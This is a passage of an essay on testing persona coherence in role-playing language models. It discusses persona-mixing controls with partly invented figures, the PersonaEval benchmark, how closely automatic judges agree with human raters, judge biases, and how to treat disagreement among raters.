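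A control for this is to mix replies from two personas and see whether raters notice. The version below is new, and its figures are invented. A researcher writes a fixed series of customers' messages and has each persona answer them in separate runs. The researcher then assembles transcripts that alternate between two runs, corrects conflicting facts such as names, and tells readers that each transcript shows one pharmacist's night. The other personas are Tom, who cares about clearing the queue, and a medieval knight.

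| Where the replies come from | Average coherence rating (0–10) |
|---|---|
| Two runs of Ines | 8.2 |
| Ines and Tom | 7.8 |
| Ines and the knight | 2.5 |

Even the transcripts made only from Ines's replies combine two runs, so all three kinds have the same number of joins. Otherwise readers might rate the mixed transcripts lower just because their replies don't follow smoothly.

The low score for the knight shows that the readers were paying attention. But replacing half of Ines's replies with Tom's lowered her rating of 8.2 by only 0.4 points, so a character that nobody had designed would have scored almost as high. It would also help to ask the readers for their reasons. If several write that Ines was getting tired, and nothing in the transcript mentions tiredness, they have supplied the explanation themselves.

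Readers may notice more if they know what to look for. The researcher could show them a mixed and an unmixed transcript side by side and ask which one contains two people. If 18 of 30 readers choose correctly, this is weak evidence that readers can tell the transcripts apart, because guessing would do at least as well 18% of the time. If 60 of 100 choose correctly, the evidence is stronger, because guessing would do at least as well only about 3% of the time.

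A small difference between the first two rows could also mean that the model plays Ines and Tom alike. Readers should therefore first compare complete, unmixed transcripts of both characters. If they can't tell the transcripts apart, the problem is in how the model plays the characters.

In a related control, Zhang and colleagues removed the personas, but not the memories, from characters played by a GPT model, and had their automatic judge grade the interviews against the removed descriptions. The average score for traits fell from 96 to 79 out of 100, just below their threshold of 80 for counting a persona as present. The median was still 90, so most of these characters scored well and a minority scored very low. Some of the high-scoring personas may have been easy to guess from the characters' memories, and others may have resembled the model's default. In either case, a score of 90 is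 weak evidence that a persona's description has had any effect.

### Can an automatic judge recognise a character?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider the ability to identify who is speaking necessary for judging role-play, and *PersonaEval* tests whether models have it. A model is given two lines of dialogue and the speaker of the first, and chooses the speaker of the second from four or five candidates, each with a profile. The 28,565 items come from English novels, Chinese screenplays and videos in which experts explain a subject to listeners at different levels.

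The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 68.8% of the time, and most of the others scored between 40% and 60%. Twenty students averaged 90.8%. Models trained to reason did better than others. Extra training on role-play data lowered accuracy in the two models that could be compared with their originals.

The gap between people and models is hard to interpret because they answered different sets of items. Zhou and colleagues dropped every item on which the model Qwen-max assigned more than 50% confidence to the right answer, so the benchmark is harder for models than ordinary dialogue. The students got items that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had confidently answered wrongly. Such items can still be easy for people, though the researchers consider them a demanding test. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

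A judge that scores Ines is also told who is speaking, so it doesn't need to identify the speaker. One of the mistakes is still relevant. Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and Ron tells him that he is getting a bit obsessed with Malfoy. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 0.75 that the speaker was Hermione and 0.10 that it was Ron. Its explanation was that the reply was cautious and logical, while Ron is usually more reactive.

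In Schneider's terms, the model relied on top-down processing and ignored a detail that should have corrected it. If it had been scoring Ron for consistency, it might well have marked this line as out of character. Such a judge would penalise familiar characters for doing something less familiar.

### Agreement between judges and people

Most studies check an automatic judge by comparing its scores with people's, and the results look good at first. Two examples are *From Facts to Insights* (2026), which studies memory in role-playing models, and *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), which studies simulated users with different communication styles. The table compares them with two of the checks by Zhang and colleagues.

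| Study | What people and the judge assessed | Agreement among people | Agreement of judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Facts to Insights* | Answers to 200 role-play queries | correlation 0.88 | correlations 0.82 and 0.84 |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Which of two dialogues would satisfy the user more | 47.4% | 59.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether an interview answer violates the persona | kappa 0.44 | kappa 0.72 |
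| Zhang and colleagues | What kind of action the persona calls for | kappa 0.51 | kappa 0.54 |

In three of the four rows, the judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other. This doesn't necessarily make it better than a person, because Zhang and colleagues compared it with the majority vote of three annotators, which is more reliable than any one annotator.

If three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, any two of them agree on 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). Their majority is right about 90% of the time, so a fourth such person agrees with it on about 74% of cases. An ordinary extra annotator would therefore pass the test that Zhang and colleagues set for their judge.

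A fairer standard follows from the same reasoning. If half of the interview answers contained a violation, people who agree with one another at a kappa of 0.44 would agree with the majority at about 0.56. The judge's 0.72 is still better. For the kind of action a persona calls for, an extra person would probably score above 0.6, and the judge scored 0.54. The judge seems to have been good at finding violations but somewhat worse than a person at working out what a character would do, which is closer to coherence than finding violations is. The annotators were three of the paper's authors, so the figures show that the judge applies their definitions much as they do, and other readers might apply different ones.

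High agreement can also come from an easy comparison. In *EvolvingWorld*, the judge matched the majority of three people 90% to 100% of the time, depending on which aspect of a character they judged. One comparison was between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much older GPT-4o. Two versions of Ines that differ by a line in the system prompt would be harder to rank.

Agreement between automatic judges and people also depends on the trait. In Contreras's comparison on 300 single samples of behaviour, the judges' ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. A developer who wants to score Ines's gentleness should check the judge on gentleness, since good results for another trait may not carry over.

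### Familiar types and fluent prose

How closely automatic judges agree with people can depend on the role being rated. *LegalWorld* (2026) simulates legal cases with models playing the participants, and compares human and automatic ratings of how well each one keeps to its role. The ratings were within one point of each other 92.8% of the time for lawyers but only 56.7% for clients. The automatic judge marked clients down for sounding legally informed, while people tolerated it.

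The judge's ratings may reflect a stereotype of clients as people who know no law. Or the human raters, who were law students, may have been unusually ready to accept legal language in ordinary speech. Adding a few former clients as raters would help to decide between these explanations.

There is less direct evidence that fluent writing raises coherence scores. Judges rewarded niceness in *HumanLLM* and favourite catchwords in Zhu's study, which shows that surface features can matter, and Zhou and colleagues cite research in which judges favoured text from their own family of models. Researchers could test fluency in isolation by rewriting Ines's terse replies as smooth, friendly paragraphs with the same advice. Her score shouldn't rise, and if anything it should fall, because she is supposed to be dry.

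Checking with a second model may not catch such a bias. In *From Facts to Insights*, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro gave almost identical scores, but two models with similar training could both favor the same kind of character.

### When raters disagree

Low agreement between an automatic judge and a human doesn't always mean the judge is bad. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared an automatic judge with one of the paper's authors on several tasks. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused a request (kappa 0.96), but much less on the quality of answers to general instructions (kappa 0.12), partly because several answers were equally acceptable.

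Some of the human raters in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* had the same difficulty. They called 22% of comparisons a tie, while the two automatic judges did so in 0.6% and 7.4%. When the researchers left out the ties, people's agreement with the judges rose from 59.0% to 76.3%. A judge that nearly always picks a winner will report differences between personas that many readers can't see.

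When an automatic judge disagrees with human raters who agree closely with one another, the judge is more likely than the raters to be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which isn't about role-play, nine people rated 300 responses and their scores correlated at 0.967 on average. Raters rarely agree this closely about characters, and the students who labelled coherence for CASPER reached a kappa of only 0.46.

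When people disagree, asking them again can help show why. In this invented example, twelve readers decide whether Ines is coherent in three transcripts and repeat the task a month later. An automatic judge rates her incoherent in all three.

| Transcript | Readers who first call her coherent | Readers who give the same answer again |
|---|---|---|
| She is dry and precise with everyone | 12 | 12 |
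| She jokes with a bored customer at five in the morning | 6 | 11 |
| She says only "Next" and "Sign here" | 6 | 6 |

The judge is wrong about the dry and precise Ines. The joking Ines is ambiguous. Half the readers think exhaustion has loosened her up, half think she has stopped being Ines, and nearly all stand by their view, so the judge's verdict is one of two defensible ones. On the last transcript, the readers seem to be guessing. A longer transcript might help them, and if it didn't, the researcher should suspect the wording of the question.

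A majority label would hide the difference between the second and third transcripts. It would be better to keep all the answers and ask the judge to predict what share of readers will find Ines coherent. A good judge would predict nearly all for the first transcript and about half for the second, and the researcher could compare its predictions with the actual shares.

Researchers often prefer material on which raters agree, because it makes a scale look reliable. But choosing characters this way would favor the one-sentence bot, about which readers would agree almost unanimously, over Hamlet, about whom they have never agreed.
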